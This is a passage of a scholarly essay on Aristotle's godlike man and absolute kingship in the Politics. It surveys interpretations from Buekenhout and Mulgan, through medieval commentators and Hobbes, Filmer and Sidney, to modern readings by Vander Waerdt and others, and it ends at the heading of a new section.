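Another of Buekenhout's arguments is weaker. He reasons that a king's benefits to his subjects depend on friendship, which Aristotle rules out between gods and men. He concludes that a godlike Alexander could not have been the benefactor that *On Kingship* told him to be. If this were right, no absolute king could benefit anyone, and absolute kingship would not be a correct constitution. Buekenhout also notes that Aristotle allows a god to be a benefactor in the *Eudemian Ethics*.

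He is more persuasive about the danger. Aristotle says in V.10 that kings lose their thrones when they claim authority over more matters than the law allows. Holding up rule without law as an ideal would have encouraged a passionate young king to become a tyrant, so Aristotle is unlikely to have recommended absolute kingship to Alexander in *On Kingship*. He could still have thought of Alexander while discussing the subject with his students in Athens.

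Aristotle also had other ways to describe Macedonian rule. Buekenhout matches it with three of the kinds of king in III.14:

- The founders of the dynasty were heroic kings, who had won land for their people.
- Later kings resembled the non-Greek type. They had wide powers and a guard of their own subjects, and in VII.2 Aristotle lists the Macedonians among non-Greek peoples. The royal family claimed Greek descent, but on Buekenhout's reading this type depends on who the subjects are.
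- Over the Greek cities, Philip and Alexander were generals. They led an alliance against Persia, as Agamemnon, Aristotle's own example of such a king, had led one against Troy.

Aristotle never classifies the Macedonian kings, so these matches are inferences, but they show that he could account for Alexander's position without inventing a fifth kind of king for him.

Buekenhout also wants to keep Alexander out of III.13 because he thinks the idea of the absolute king would lose its philosophical interest if Aristotle had introduced it to please his Macedonian friends. That may explain why philosophers dislike identifying the godlike man with Alexander, but it isn't evidence against doing so. A real person can prompt an argument without affecting whether it is a good one.

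### What the dates allow

Nobody knows when Aristotle wrote Book III. He mentions the murder of Philip (336 BC) in V.10, so he wrote or revised that passage in or after that year, but Book III may be older. If he wrote it in the 340s, Alexander was still a boy or a teenager and had done nothing that would lead anyone to compare him to a god. If the comparison refers to the divine honours that Alexander wanted towards the end of his life, Aristotle must have written it very late, since Alexander died in 323 and Aristotle in 322.

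Politics V.10 is more useful because its mention of Philip's death helps date it. In the same chapter, Aristotle remarks that nobody now stands out enough to be a true king. He may have written this before Philip died, but he would hardly have left it in after Alexander became king if he had thought his former pupil was the exception.

Richard Mulgan also regards the godlike man as hypothetical, but he proposed in 1974 that Alexander was probably somewhere in Aristotle's thoughts. In a passage that Buekenhout quotes, Mulgan suggests that the theory would have led people to ask whether Alexander was godlike enough to justify absolute rule, and that the answer was probably no. On this view, Aristotle gave his readers a standard for rejecting kings who claimed to be above the law. Mulgan's proposal fits V.10 better than Kelsen's does, and it does not depend on when Aristotle wrote Book III,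 because his students could have asked the same question about any king.

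## Medieval and early modern uses: popes, kings and republicans

Some medieval scholars used the godlike man much as Mulgan suggests, to deny real kings a place above the law, while others used the same chapters to raise kings and popes above it. The *Politics* reached them only in the 1260s, when the Flemish friar William of Moerbeke translated it into Latin. Teachers at Paris soon turned III.15 into a standard question for debate, whether it is better for the best man or the best law to rule. *Optimus vir, optima lex* (Chen 2023) traces their answers up to the 1320s. Commentators on Roman law already called the emperor a living law on earth, an idea easily connected with Aristotle's remark that outstanding men are themselves a law.

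### Peter of Auvergne and the reason in a law

Aquinas's *Commentary on the Politics*, from about 1270 to 1272, breaks off at III.8, five chapters before the godlike man appears. Peter of Auvergne, who taught in the arts faculty at Paris, wrote the rest. Lanza, in *Petrus de Alvernia*, calls Peter's work the standard commentary on the *Politics* until the late sixteenth century, so for some three hundred years many people read about the godlike man with Peter's explanations.

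Aquinas had touched on the question in his commentary on the *Ethics*, where Aristotle says that we let reason rule and not a man. Aquinas took "reason" to mean either the law or a man who acts by reason. Peter also measures both by reason, but he notes that a good man reasons well himself, while a law is reasonable only because its maker reasoned well. He infers that a law can never be more reasonable than its maker. Laws are also general, while much of a city's business consists of particular cases that need judgement. Peter concludes that the rule of the best man is better in itself and the rule of law is better only "accidentally", the scholastic term for "because of circumstances". The main circumstance is that real men are imperfect, and even the most virtuous have passions.

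The claim that a law cannot be wiser than its maker is doubtful. Many people may revise a law over a century, each correcting a fault that the others missed, and the law can end up containing more good sense than any of them had. The opponents of kingship whom Aristotle cites in III.16 made a similar point when they said that experience improves the laws.

Peter's ruler makes the laws and governs by them as long as they settle the case. When a law fails, he uses his own practical wisdom to judge the case, then makes a new law to fill the gap. A well-ordered people elects him and may correct him. The historian Thomas Renna sees absolutism here, but Chen disagrees, and the people's right to correct the ruler supports Chen. Peter accepts that a good man's judgement is superior to a rule, but he keeps the ruler subject to the people's judgement, whereas Aristotle exempts the man whom nobody could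 properly rule.

His formula became popular partly because it suited both sides. Radulphus Brito, writing on the *Ethics* between 1295 and 1299, repeated Peter's arguments, then observed that the best men are very rare and so advised cities to entrust as much as possible to law. Brito could accept everything Aristotle says about the outstanding man without having to obey anybody because of it. This argument was useful to people who lived under kings, because it let them accept Aristotle's authority and still deny that a king's judgement should replace the law.

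### The education and taxes of Philip the Fair

Giles of Rome, a friar and theologian who had probably studied under Aquinas, finished *De regimine principum* ("On the Government of Princes") between 1277 and 1280. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giles of Rome* notes that he dedicated it to his royal pupil, the future Philip IV (the Fair) of France. Giles asks whether the best king or the best law should rule a kingdom, and chooses the king. He argues that human law depends on the king, who makes it, gives it binding force, and corrects it where its general terms produce a bad result.

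Giles places the king under natural law, which he says God has impressed on everyone's mind. Aristotle reports an argument against absolute kingship in III.16, that whoever wants law to rule wants God and reason to rule. Giles turns this into a defense of absolute kingship by replying that God does rule when a king follows right reason and natural law. His defense works only if the king follows natural law, and Chen finds Giles vague about what that law requires and how to interpret it.

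Giles also leaves out the condition that mattered most to Aristotle, that the king surpass everyone else in virtue. The best king may be better than the best law, but Philip was going to inherit France however virtuous he was. The book was meant to give him a good education, which might improve him, but Aristotle never suggests that education entitles a king to rule without law.

In 1294–96 Philip imposed taxes to pay for wars in Flanders and Aquitaine. Godfrey of Fontaines, a theologian at Paris, discussed whether a ruler may levy a tax for the common benefit when the need for it is not obvious, and whether his subjects have to pay. Chen reports that the historian Matthew Kempshall takes this to be a comment on Philip's taxes. Godfrey approaches the question by comparing the best man with the best law. Like Aristotle, he describes the ideal ruler in generous terms, as a supremely good and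 prudent man with heroic virtue, almost divine. But he says that passion can disturb even this man and that law is stronger and more secure, so the city should settle by law whatever it can. The ruler's right to govern comes from the whole community, whose members are free and obey him voluntarily, so the tax needs their consent. Godfrey is vague about how they should give it, but in one case he discusses, the ruler reaches a considered opinion with just and honest counsellors.

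Godfrey's position protects subjects better than Brito's because it would hold even if the best man existed. But it requires Godfrey to disagree with Aristotle about what such a man is like, since a man whom passion could still lead astray would not have full virtue in Aristotle's sense. Godfrey could answer that no human being has virtue of that kind, but then he too would be relying on the best man's absence.

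McGrade, Kilcullen and Kempshall (2000), in *James of Viterbo*, link Godfrey's use of Book III to his anger at popes as well as kings. He and another Paris theologian, Henry of Ghent, resented papal taxes and the bull *Ad fructus uberes*, which let friars preach and hear confessions without the local clergy's permission. Both looked to Aristotle for the view that a ruler needs the counsel and consent of the community's wiser members.

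### Ruling like God

Christian writers could take the word "godlike" more literally than Aristotle had. James of Viterbo, an Augustinian friar like Giles, thought an ideal government would have both the best men and the best laws, but he preferred law if he had to choose between them in ordinary politics. He thought a ruler inspired by God would be better than any human law, but laws given by God himself would be better still.

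Gerald Odonis, a Franciscan who taught at Toulouse, went much further in a commentary on the *Ethics* from 1323–25. He asks whether a city is better off with a good man and no good law or with good law and no good man. Law, he says, is dead and written on dead skin (parchment), while the good man is living justice. He argues that the good man surpasses law in power, because he can set an example as well as command. The good man also surpasses it in prudence, because the moral life consists of particular choices that no general statement can make for anyone, and in justice, because he wills and does what is just, while law only states it.

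Gerald answers the objection that passion corrupts even good rulers by saying that the best man overcomes his passions, as Christ was tempted and did not sin. This fully answers the objection, but only for a ruler who resembles Christ, and Gerald never considers what a lesser ruler would do with such power. Elsewhere in the commentary he says that a sovereign prince should govern above the laws "like God", and that a judge should ignore legal procedure when it gets in the way of justice. According to Chen, Gerald counted the pope and the king of France as sovereigns of this sort. Brito had reasoned that because the ideal man is rare, nobody should have his privileges. Gerald gives them to the holders of two offices without showing that a pope or a king of France has the virtue to earn them. His fellow Franciscan Francis of Meyronnes, who did not take up Aristotle's question, wanted every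 secular ruler to be subject to the pope.

Marsilius of Padua attacked the papacy's claims in *The Defender of Peace*, which he completed in 1324, while Gerald was writing. In chapter 11 of its first part, he uses the arguments of *Politics* III.15 and III.16 to show that even a virtuous ruler should judge by law, since ignorance or hidden feeling may mislead any single judge. He compares law to one eye made out of many, because it collects what many people have seen over a long time. He accepts that rulers need practical wisdom for cases the law cannot settle, but not that anyone's wisdom can replace the law. He holds that the power to make law belongs to the whole body of citizens or its "weightier part". Since priests do not receive coercive power from that body merely by being priests, he concludes that the pope has no such power over kings or anyone else. Marsilius could therefore use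 the same argument against any ruler or pope who claimed to be above the law, whether because of his virtue or his office.

Nicole Oresme translated the *Politics* into French for Charles V in about 1372 and added his own comments. He was among the Aristotelian scholars who quarrelled with the king's lawyers. According to *Theory on Citizenship in Late Medieval France*, these scholars thought the lawyers promoted only the monarchy's own laws and neglected the higher laws of an Aristotelian city. Charles paid both groups, and in 1374 he had one of the lawyers, Évrart de Trémaugon, draft an ordinance that let French kings come of age at fourteen, and he justified it with the Roman principle that the laws do not bind the ruler. Aristotle had reserved that freedom for a man of incomparable virtue. Such virtue requires practical wisdom, which takes experience that a boy of fourteen could hardly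 have.

### Hobbes and Filmer do without virtue

Thomas Hobbes defended absolute power in seventeenth-century England without basing it on a ruler's superior virtue. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), he rejects Aristotle's claim in Book I of the *Politics* that some people are naturally fit to command and others to serve. Hobbes thinks that masters and servants exist by consent. He argues from experience that very few people are so foolish that they would not rather govern themselves, and that people who think themselves wise seldom win fights against those who distrust their own wisdom. Even if people are naturally unequal, he adds, they think themselves equal and will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone must acknowledge everyone else as an equal.

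The last argument applies to anyone whose superiority is open to dispute, including every king Hobbes could have known, though it would not apply to the rulers of *Politics* VII.14, whose superiority is so evident that nobody could think himself their equal. Hobbes still wanted an absolute sovereign, but he derived the sovereign's power from the subjects' agreement, so the sovereign could be a person of ordinary merit or an assembly.

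Sir Robert Filmer argues in *Patriarcha or the Natural Power of Kings* that God gave Adam a father's authority over all his descendants and that kings have inherited or otherwise acquired it. The book came out in 1680, long after his death, during a dispute over whether Parliament could keep Charles II's Catholic brother James from the throne. In *Observations upon Aristotle's Politiques* (1652), Filmer counts Hobbes among those who, in his view, wrongly believe that humans were originally free. He also says that pagan philosophers could not explain how government began because they did not know how God had created the world, but he still wanted Aristotle's support.

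The sixteenth-century scholar Denis Lambin translated a sentence of III.16 into Latin as saying that it is unnatural for one man to be lord of all the citizens when a city consists of equals. Filmer points out that Lambin left out a small word, and that Aristotle says only that it seems so "to some". People who relied on the Latin had credited Aristotle with a belief in natural equality that he was only reporting. Filmer is right about the sentence, though in III.17 Aristotle agrees that one man should not have authority over everyone where people really are equal.

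Filmer then misreads the chapter in the other direction. He has Aristotle say that "a perfect kingdom" is one where the king rules everything by his own will, because a king under law "makes no kind of kingdom at all". The notes to a Spanish translation, *Observaciones sobre las formas de gobierno en la Política de Aristóteles*, print the Greek, in which Aristotle makes two separate remarks. He defines absolute kingship without calling it perfect, and he says that a king under law is not a separate kind of constitution. Filmer treats the definition as praise and the second remark as a reason for it.

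The godlike man would have been awkward for Filmer's argument. If virtue gave a right to rule, a subject could ask whether the king had enough of it, and Filmer wants to prevent that question. He says that a child who inherits a crown has a father's right over "many a greyheaded multitude", and that it does not matter how kings come by their power. He calls it dangerous and uncertain to hold, as Aristotle does, that nature intends the wise to rule. He appeals to virtue mainly to argue against democracy. He cites the Athenians' expulsion of Aristides the Just as evidence that popular governments keep good men down. He argues that the wicked are always the majority, so a people that promoted the virtuous would soon lose its power to them.

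### Sidney's missing king

Algernon Sidney, who had fought for Parliament in the English Civil War, wrote a long reply to Filmer, *Discourses Concerning Government*. Liberty Fund's *Sidney, Filmer & Locke on Monarchical Power* notes that it has three chapters to match Filmer's three. The prosecution used the unpublished manuscript as evidence against Sidney, and Charles II had him executed for treason in 1683. The book appeared in 1698.

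In Section 10 of the second chapter, the republican Sidney praises the godlike man more warmly than Filmer ever does. He writes, "Wheresoever such a man appears, he ought to reign." Sidney holds that a people is better off under this man than in possession of its liberty, or rather that it still has its liberty, which is never safer than in his care. He thinks anyone who refuses to submit to such a man deserves death. He also condemns peoples who kill or banish such a man, or force him down to the level of others, so he would not allow ostracism. But if no such man exists, Sidney says "there is no natural king", and all the privileges of the position vanish because there is nobody to hold them.

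In the same section, Sidney claims that Aristotle wanted even this king to be limited by law, and he quotes the line from III.16 about adding a wild animal to the government. But in that line Aristotle is reporting the argument of kingship's opponents. Sidney makes the same mistake that Filmer found in Lambin's readers. He also contradicts himself, because he has just called the true king "a living law to himself and others".

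Sidney's main argument, in Section 23 of the third chapter, does not depend on the quotation. It concerns who could qualify for absolute power. He holds that power is just only if it serves the purposes for which people form a society, and that nobody can direct absolute power to those purposes unless he has more wisdom, justice, courage and goodness than all his subjects put together. Since no such man or line of men can be found, Sidney concludes that nobody should receive absolute power and that any grant a people has already made is void. To the objection that Aristotle wasted his time describing a man who never appears, he replies that the description is useful because it rules out everyone else as an absolute king.

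Sidney argues in the same way as Brito, but Brito had only recommended relying on law, while Sidney concludes that existing absolute kings are usurpers. The weakest step is his claim about ability. In his theory of fair shares, Aristotle compares a man with everyone else combined to determine what he deserves. Sidney uses this comparison to determine what a man is able to do, but a king might govern tolerably well with less virtue than a whole nation has in total. The argument is much stronger when applied to desert, since a royalist who appealed to Aristotle would have to claim that his king outweighed the entire population. Sidney also goes beyond Aristotle in saying that such a man can never be found, since Aristotle says this only of his own time.

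The argument is most damaging to hereditary monarchy, which Filmer's book was published to defend. Sidney says that even if the first king of a dynasty had fully matched Aristotle's description, his descendants would have no claim through him if they lacked the virtues for which the people had accepted him.

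## The charge of contradiction and the heroic king

Readers from Peter of Auvergne to Sidney asked what the godlike man implied about the rulers of their own day. Since the late nineteenth century, scholars have mostly asked whether Aristotle can allow for such a man without contradicting himself. According to Riesbeck's dissertation, *Monarchy and political community in Aristotle's Politics*, scholars have argued for more than a century that Aristotle cannot.

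### Free citizens under a permanent ruler

The charge of contradiction rests on Aristotle's own claims. He says that a city is a community of free people, and that its citizens share in ruling and being ruled, normally by taking turns. An absolute king has authority over everything for life. A city that accepts one therefore seems to have no citizens left, because no one in it both rules and is ruled. Yet Aristotle counts kingship among the correct constitutions of cities, and in III.17 he calls the godlike man's rule just.

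Riesbeck finds two complaints here. The moral complaint is that kingship shuts capable people out of office, which looks unjust. The conceptual complaint is that a constitution is an ordering of offices, but an absolute king decides everything as he likes, so his rule seems to be a constitution that doesn't meet the definition of one. An answer to the moral complaint can leave the conceptual one unresolved. If the godlike man deserves all the power, giving it to him doesn't wrong the others, but they may no longer be living in a city.

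The *Nicomachean Ethics* has the same difficulty. Lockwood (2006), in *The Best Regime of Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, examines VIII.10, where Aristotle gives two arguments for ranking kingship as the best constitution. The first is that a true king lacks nothing, so he looks to his subjects' good, while a tyrant looks to his own. The second is that tyranny is plainly the worst constitution, so its opposite must be the best. Lockwood points out that the first argument puts kingship above tyranny but not above aristocracy, which also aims at the common good. The second assumes that kingship is at the opposite end of the scale from tyranny, which is what Aristotle needed to show. In V.6, Aristotle also says that we let law rule rather than a man, because a man rules in his own interest and becomes a tyrant.

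Lockwood thinks virtue is the real reason for the ranking. Lawgivers succeed if they make people good, and the *Ethics* uses a king's authority as a model for moral education and for reason's control over desire. But this leads him to a paradox. If people become better by taking part in politics, how can the best constitution deny them a direct part? Bielskis (2023), in *The Best Constitution for the Flourishing Lives*, also finds that Aristotle's praise of monarchy is in tension with his account of human ends.

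### An empty hypothesis?

The simplest answer to the charge of contradiction is that Aristotle did not intend the godlike man as a serious possibility. Finlayson, in *Aristotle and William H. Riker*, reports that Newman and Mulgan both treat him as an empty hypothesis. Newman published *Politics of Aristotle*, a Greek text with a long commentary, between 1887 and 1902, and Mulgan wrote two articles on absolute rule in 1974. On this reading, Aristotle follows the principle of merit to its limit, says what would happen if one man surpassed everyone, and moves on because no such man exists. The contradiction is then harmless, since it could arise only in a city that will never exist.

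Aristotle gives this reading some support. He says in VII.14 that such superiority is not easy to find, and in V.10 that kingships no longer arise. In III.17 he says it is not natural for a part to surpass the whole, as this man does.

But Mulgan's work suggests that the hypothesis could apply to real cases. *A Note on Aristotle's Absolute Ruler* (Mulgan 1974) discusses the phrase "not comparable" in III.13. Buekenhout reports that Mulgan takes it to describe a difference in kind, while other scholars take it to mean that the man outweighs all the others combined. In his other article, Mulgan argues that the virtue an absolute king needs is relative to the virtue of his subjects. If so, a man of fairly ordinary excellence might qualify among people who had very little.

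Richard Robinson doubted instead whether Aristotle's kinds of kingship are consistent. His translation with comments, published in 1962, reappeared with an essay by Keyt as *Politics. Books III and IV* (1995). Robinson is troubled that Aristotle treats the non-Greek king and the elected dictator as kings in III.14 but as tyrants in IV.10, and he complains that Aristotle never says whether they govern for their own good or the public's. Riesbeck replies that Aristotle does say, because in calling them tyrannical he means that they do not aim at the common good. This answers Robinson's complaint, but it means that two of the five kinds of king fail Aristotle's test for a correct constitution.

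The absolute king avoids that problem but faces another. In IV.10 Aristotle describes a third kind of tyranny, the counterpart of absolute kingship, in which one man answers to nobody and rules people as good as himself, or better, for his own advantage and against their will. The best constitution and the worst therefore have the same legal form and differ only in the ruler's character and his subjects' attitude.

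Buekenhout's case against dismissing the godlike man depends on how often the figure appears. He counts five passages: two in III.13, one in III.17, one in VII.3 and one in VII.14. He argues that they all express the same idea and that Aristotle must therefore have thought it important. The count is a little generous, because the two passages in III.13 belong to one argument and III.17 refers back to both. Book III therefore contains a single discussion, to which Book VII adds two remarks. Repetition also doesn't show that the godlike man is more than a hypothesis. In VII.14 Aristotle says that permanent rulers would be better if they surpassed everyone else as gods do, and then immediately sets the case aside.

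The position of the passages is better evidence than their number. Most of them concern the best constitution, and Aristotle holds that a writer describing it may assume any favourable conditions but nothing impossible (1265a17–18). If he had thought the godlike man impossible, he would have had no reason to provide for him there. Newman himself believed that Books VII and VIII should come straight after Book III, because Book III ends by promising an inquiry into the best constitution. In that order, the godlike man appears throughout one continuous discussion. In the last chapter of Book III, Aristotle even says that the same education and habits make a good man, a statesman and a king (1288a39–b2), and he would hardly have said how to educate a king whom he regarded as a mere figure of speech.

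Mary Nichols, whom Buekenhout also discusses, goes further than Newman and Mulgan. She thinks a man of surpassing virtue is a contradiction in terms, because Aristotle defines virtue as a mean, and his word for the man's superiority, *hyperbolē*, is also his word for excess. But Aristotle uses the word elsewhere for plain superiority, and in *Nicomachean Ethics* VII.1 he speaks without irony of men who become gods through *hyperbolē* of virtue.

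The case matters even though Newman and Mulgan are right that Aristotle did not expect to meet this man. A principle that leads to an intolerable result in an imaginary case may be a bad principle, and Aristotle considers the result here and accepts it. He must therefore believe that free people are entitled to take turns in office only as long as they are roughly equal. An interpreter who wants to defend him has to explain why good citizens would be right to give up their turns.

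### Which cities may banish him

Vander Waerdt offered the fullest explanation in 1985. He first narrows the problem to the best constitution, the only one in which a king displaces people who are fit to rule. He holds that every other constitution may justly ostracise the godlike man, so in those cases either the city sends him away or the people are naturally suited to kings and lose nothing they deserve.

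III.17 is hard to fit into this scheme, because Aristotle does not limit his ban on ostracising such a man to the best constitution. Vander Waerdt could reply that Aristotle is still talking about the people suited to kingship whom he has just described, but that would not help much, because such a people need not be the citizens of the best constitution either.

He also cites IV.10 for the claim that kingship over free people is otherwise bound to be tyranny. But the tyrant in that chapter rules his equals or betters for his own benefit. A godlike man in an ordinary city would rule people far below him for their benefit, so he would not be a tyrant in that sense. The claim that ordinary cities may banish him therefore rests mainly on Aristotle's silence about such cities in III.13.

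If the ban on ostracism is general, the reason for obeying the man must also hold in ordinary cities. Vander Waerdt's own reason depends on how people live in the best city, so it does not hold in ordinary ones.

### Freedom from office

In VII.14 Aristotle divides life into occupation and leisure, and into war and peace, and actions into those that are necessary or useful and those that are noble. He says people should go to war for the sake of peace and work for the sake of leisure. By leisure (*scholē*) he means time for activities worth doing for themselves, not simply rest. Courage and endurance are virtues for occupation, and philosophy is for leisure. People need justice and moderation at all times, but most of all when they are at leisure and prosperous, because good fortune makes them arrogant.

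Few citizens of any city would have a gift for metaphysics, so Vander Waerdt follows the scholar Carnes Lord in taking "philosophy" here to mean a shared culture of music, poetry and the other arts. He calls this culture public philosophy, the closest a whole city can come to the contemplative life.

Vander Waerdt's argument depends on the fact that holding office counts as occupation. Aristotle says in VII.3 that the best life is active, but he adds that an active life need not involve other people, and that thinking for its own sake is more truly active than thinking for the sake of results. Even a city with no foreign dealings can be active within itself. Vander Waerdt concludes that the citizens can live the best life without governing, and that governing gets in the way of it. If they have no king, they take turns governing, each looking after the others' affairs in return for the same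 service later. If a godlike man appears, he takes over all the governing, and they can spend all their time on what the city is for. Replacing aristocracy with kingship then completes their way of life instead of changing it, so they have no reason to banish him.

This would help explain why the man should rule alone when he could rule together with the others, which was the problem Keyt's test raised. On Vander Waerdt's account, even an assembly that always took his advice would harm the citizens by wasting their time.

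It is less clear how much time a king would save the citizens. Suppose a city of 1,000 citizens fills 100 offices a year and everyone takes equal turns. Each citizen then serves one year in ten, and also loses some days to the assembly and the courts. A king could give most of that time back, but he would still need judges and generals, and the citizens would still have to be soldiers. The citizens would gain a modest amount of time, which seems a small return for giving up self-government for life.

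Aristotle does not always treat politics as drudgery. In I.7 he says that masters who can afford a steward leave the supervision of their slaves to him and take up politics or philosophy themselves. Here politics is one of the things a free man does with his leisure. Buekenhout notes that Fred Miller and C. C. W. Taylor both object that Vander Waerdt underrates the value Aristotle gives to political participation.

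The need for practical wisdom makes the difficulty worse. As Vander Waerdt acknowledges at the start of his article, Aristotle seems to think that a good citizen becomes a good man through ruling, because ruling is how he gains practical wisdom. Since full virtue requires practical wisdom, a king who gives citizens leisure by ruling in their place may deprive them of both political skill and the complete justice and moderation that, according to VII.15, they need to use that leisure well.

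Vander Waerdt answers that Aristotle has separated the active life from politics. This shows that the citizens could be active without holding office, but not how they would acquire practical wisdom. A better answer is in *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.8, where Aristotle recognises practical wisdom about a person's own life and household as well as about the city. The citizens would still govern their households, and might learn to deliberate well there. It is doubtful that this would be enough, since Aristotle insists in the first chapter of the *Politics* that running a household and running a city are different in kind.

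Buekenhout's main objection is that Aristotle never gives Vander Waerdt's reason, since he does not say in any of the five passages that the king's rule benefits his subjects. Aristotle says in III.17 and VII.3 that this rule is just, and in III.13 that treating the man as an equal would wrong him, so the argument seems to be about what the man deserves. Aristotle does say in VII.14 that permanent rule would be "better", but Buekenhout takes this to mean better given that such men have appeared.

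He is right that Aristotle never mentions leisure in explaining why people should obey the godlike man, but he goes too far in separating what is just from what benefits the subjects. Aristotle identifies justice with the common good in III.12 and begins his discussion of kingship in III.14 by asking whether it benefits a city. A kingship that was good only for the king would be a tyranny by Aristotle's definition. So the subjects must gain something, at least by being better governed. Vander Waerdt's suggestion about what else they gain is a reasonable guess, built from Book VII and applied to passages that do not contain it. Buekenhout reports a similar criticism from Carol Atack, that Vander Waerdt constructs a model which is not in the text and that Aristotle is exploring the idea of a king of surpassing virtue rather than supporting it.

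### Spirited men

Even if the citizens would be better off under a king, they might not want one. Aristotle had objected to Plato that spirited men resent permanent rulers, and his own citizens are spirited too, as he wants them to be. Spirit (*thumos*) is the part of the soul that gets angry, feels pride and resists being pushed around. In VII.7 he says that the peoples of Asia have intelligence but lack spirit, and so live as subjects and slaves, while the peoples of cold Europe have spirit but too little intelligence to govern themselves well. He thinks the Greeks have both, which makes them free and capable of ruling.

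Spirit is also the source of affection. Aristotle notes in the same chapter that people get angrier with friends who slight them than with strangers. For this reason he rejects Plato's idea that guardians should be gentle to those they know and fierce to those they don't. He says great-souled men are harsh only to wrongdoers.

Vander Waerdt builds on this double character. Spirit supports political rule because it makes citizens friendly to one another and motivates them to become good enough for office, but it also threatens that rule because men who enjoy command may want to command other cities as well. A city that governs itself is therefore always at risk of turning to conquest and neglecting its music. Vander Waerdt argues that a permanent king removes this danger by turning his citizens' attention away from power.

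Vander Waerdt thinks that education can make them accept this. Spirit drives people towards whatever they have learned to find noble. If they have grown up with the musical training of Book VIII, they will want distinction in the activities of leisure and will see office as a chore. He finds support in II.7, where Aristotle says that nobody becomes a tyrant to get out of the cold. The greatest crimes come from excessive desire rather than need, and people who want pleasures that depend on themselves alone should look for them in philosophy. Plato and Xenophon both show Socrates curing the young Glaucon of his wish to rule, but Vander Waerdt concedes that Aristotle offers no such example.

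The passage in II.7 supports less than Vander Waerdt needs. Aristotle recommends philosophy there because all other pleasures require other people. A person can practise philosophy in the strict sense without others, but a concert requires musicians. So the cure would work only for the few citizens with a talent for theory, and Vander Waerdt has already said that the city's common culture is broader than philosophy in this sense.

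His two claims about spirit also weaken each other. If education can make proud men gladly give up office for ever, it can surely keep them from attacking their neighbours while they take turns ruling at home, so the city does not need a king to prevent conquest. If education cannot make them willing to give up office for ever, the city may need a king, but its citizens will not accept him.

Aristotle takes spirit more seriously in his own arrangement for the best city. In VII.9 and VII.14 the younger men fight and the older men govern. Aristotle says that nobody resents obeying his elders, particularly when he will have their position himself at the right age. A king for life takes the prospect of office away from armed men, and Vander Waerdt himself says that citizens strive for virtue while they have that prospect, but that spirit drives them to rebel when it disappears.

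### The virtue of a hero

The king's willingness to rule also needs explaining. If leisure is so much better than office, a wise man should refuse to give up his leisure. Plato had to compel his philosophers to govern, but Aristotle cannot do the same because nobody has the authority to compel the godlike man. Vander Waerdt solves this problem by arguing that the king has a different kind of excellence from that of his subjects.

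He finds it in *Nicomachean Ethics* VII.1. Aristotle lists three states of character to avoid: vice, weakness of will and bestiality. Their respective opposites are virtue, self-control and a superhuman virtue that he calls heroic and divine. He illustrates this last state with Homer's Priam, who said that his son Hector seemed the child of a god, not of a mortal man. Neither a beast nor a god has virtue or vice, and a god's state is more honourable than virtue. People with superhuman virtue are rare, as bestial people are, and the Spartans call a man "divine" when they admire him very much.

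Aristotle never names heroic virtue as the king's qualification in the *Politics*, but Vander Waerdt infers it from his language. The man of III.13 is like a god among human beings, the rulers of VII.14 would differ from other people as gods and heroes do, and in IV.2 Aristotle calls kingship the first and most divine constitution. The inference is plausible, especially for VII.14, and Keyt also thinks the godlike man's virtue must be of this higher kind.

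If this reading is right, it explains why the many cannot outweigh the king by adding up their virtue, since his differs in kind from theirs. It also explains why he wants to rule. A philosopher loses his happiness when he takes office, but a hero finds his in great deeds done for other people. His rule suits the citizens too, because he wants the work and they want leisure. The reading also agrees with Themistius' report that Aristotle thought philosophy could get in a king's way.

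Vander Waerdt admits that under this solution king and subjects no longer have a virtue in common and their happiness consists in different things. He also admits that Aristotle does not say how such a king would spend his days. The example of Hector is not reassuring, since Hector never ruled Troy and was famous for fighting, which Aristotle classes as occupation and wants only for the sake of peace. A king who is happiest doing great deeds may well go looking for wars, the very danger he was supposed to remove. Vander Waerdt relies on the king's generosity to prevent this, but Homer's heroes are at least as fond of glory as of doing good to others.

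A difference in kind also threatens the king's claim to rule. Buekenhout draws on the *Physics*, where Aristotle's examples of things that cannot be compared include a pen, a wine and a musical note. All of them can be "sharp", but a pen cannot be sharper than a note, because the word means something different in each case. If the king's virtue differs from his subjects' virtue in this way, it makes no sense to say that he surpasses them in virtue, which was his only title to rule. Keyt answers that incommensurable things can still be better or worse than one another. But a god might be nobler than any statesman and have no interest in harbours or lawsuits, and under the theory of fair shares, the king must be better at the city's work as well as a nobler kind of being.

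III.13 suggests a way to meet this objection. The godlike man has political capacity as well as virtue, and W. R. Newell's 1987 article *Superlative Virtue* identifies that capacity with practical wisdom, as does Buekenhout. Practical wisdom is a human virtue that the citizens of an aristocracy would also have, so they could judge the king by how well he deliberates about things they understand. But the more they share this standard with him, the less his excellence seems different in kind from theirs, and the stronger their claim to a proportionate share of power becomes. Vander Waerdt's reading protects the king's monopoly on power by making him unlike his subjects, but that difference also makes his right to power harder to explain.

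Aristotle's remarks on kinship do not settle how much a king should differ from his subjects. In III.13 he says that laws are for people who are equal in birth and capacity, which implies that the godlike man is unequal in both. But in I.12, where he compares a king to a father, he says that a king should be naturally superior to his subjects and yet of the same stock. A father is wiser than his children, but he was once a child himself and they can grow up to be like him, whereas the subjects of a heroic king can't expect to become like their king.

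### A city or a household

Vander Waerdt tries to show that the citizens would be happy under a king. Newell's article concerns the conflict between monarchy and the political community. Buekenhout cites it as the main earlier study to notice that III.13 treats the godlike man's rule as something other than political rule. Aristotle says there that such a man is no longer part of the city, which is the community in which political rule takes place. On this reading, the conflict between kingship and political community is in Aristotle's own text and was not created by critics who overlooked a qualification.

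This conflict follows from Aristotle's own theory of fair shares. Virtue normally justifies political rule among equals, in which many people govern together, because each of them has some virtue. But when one man's virtue is beyond all comparison with the others', the same principle justifies ending shared rule and giving him all the power.

In Book II Aristotle attacks Plato for wanting the city to be as unified as possible. He says that a city is by nature made up of a number of different people, and that if it becomes more and more unified it will turn into a household and then into a single person. Even if someone could bring this about, he ought not to, because it would destroy the city (1261a16–22). In III.14 Aristotle compares absolute kingship to the management of a household. By his own argument against Plato, then, a people that accepted the godlike man as king would be much closer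 to ceasing to be a city.

Leisure does not answer this, because citizens with music, poetry and a wise king might live very well, but so do the children of a good father, and Aristotle calls children citizens only in an incomplete sense. Vander Waerdt compares the heroic kingship to Plato's *Republic*, which the *Laws* describes as a city for gods or the children of gods, and political rule to the second-best city that human beings can actually have. The comparison fits Aristotle's doubts about ever finding such a king, but it does not explain how a community whose adult members have no part in ruling could count as the best kind of city, when Aristotle defines a citizen in III.1 by his share in judging and holding office.

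## Whether citizens keep a share in the city under an absolute king

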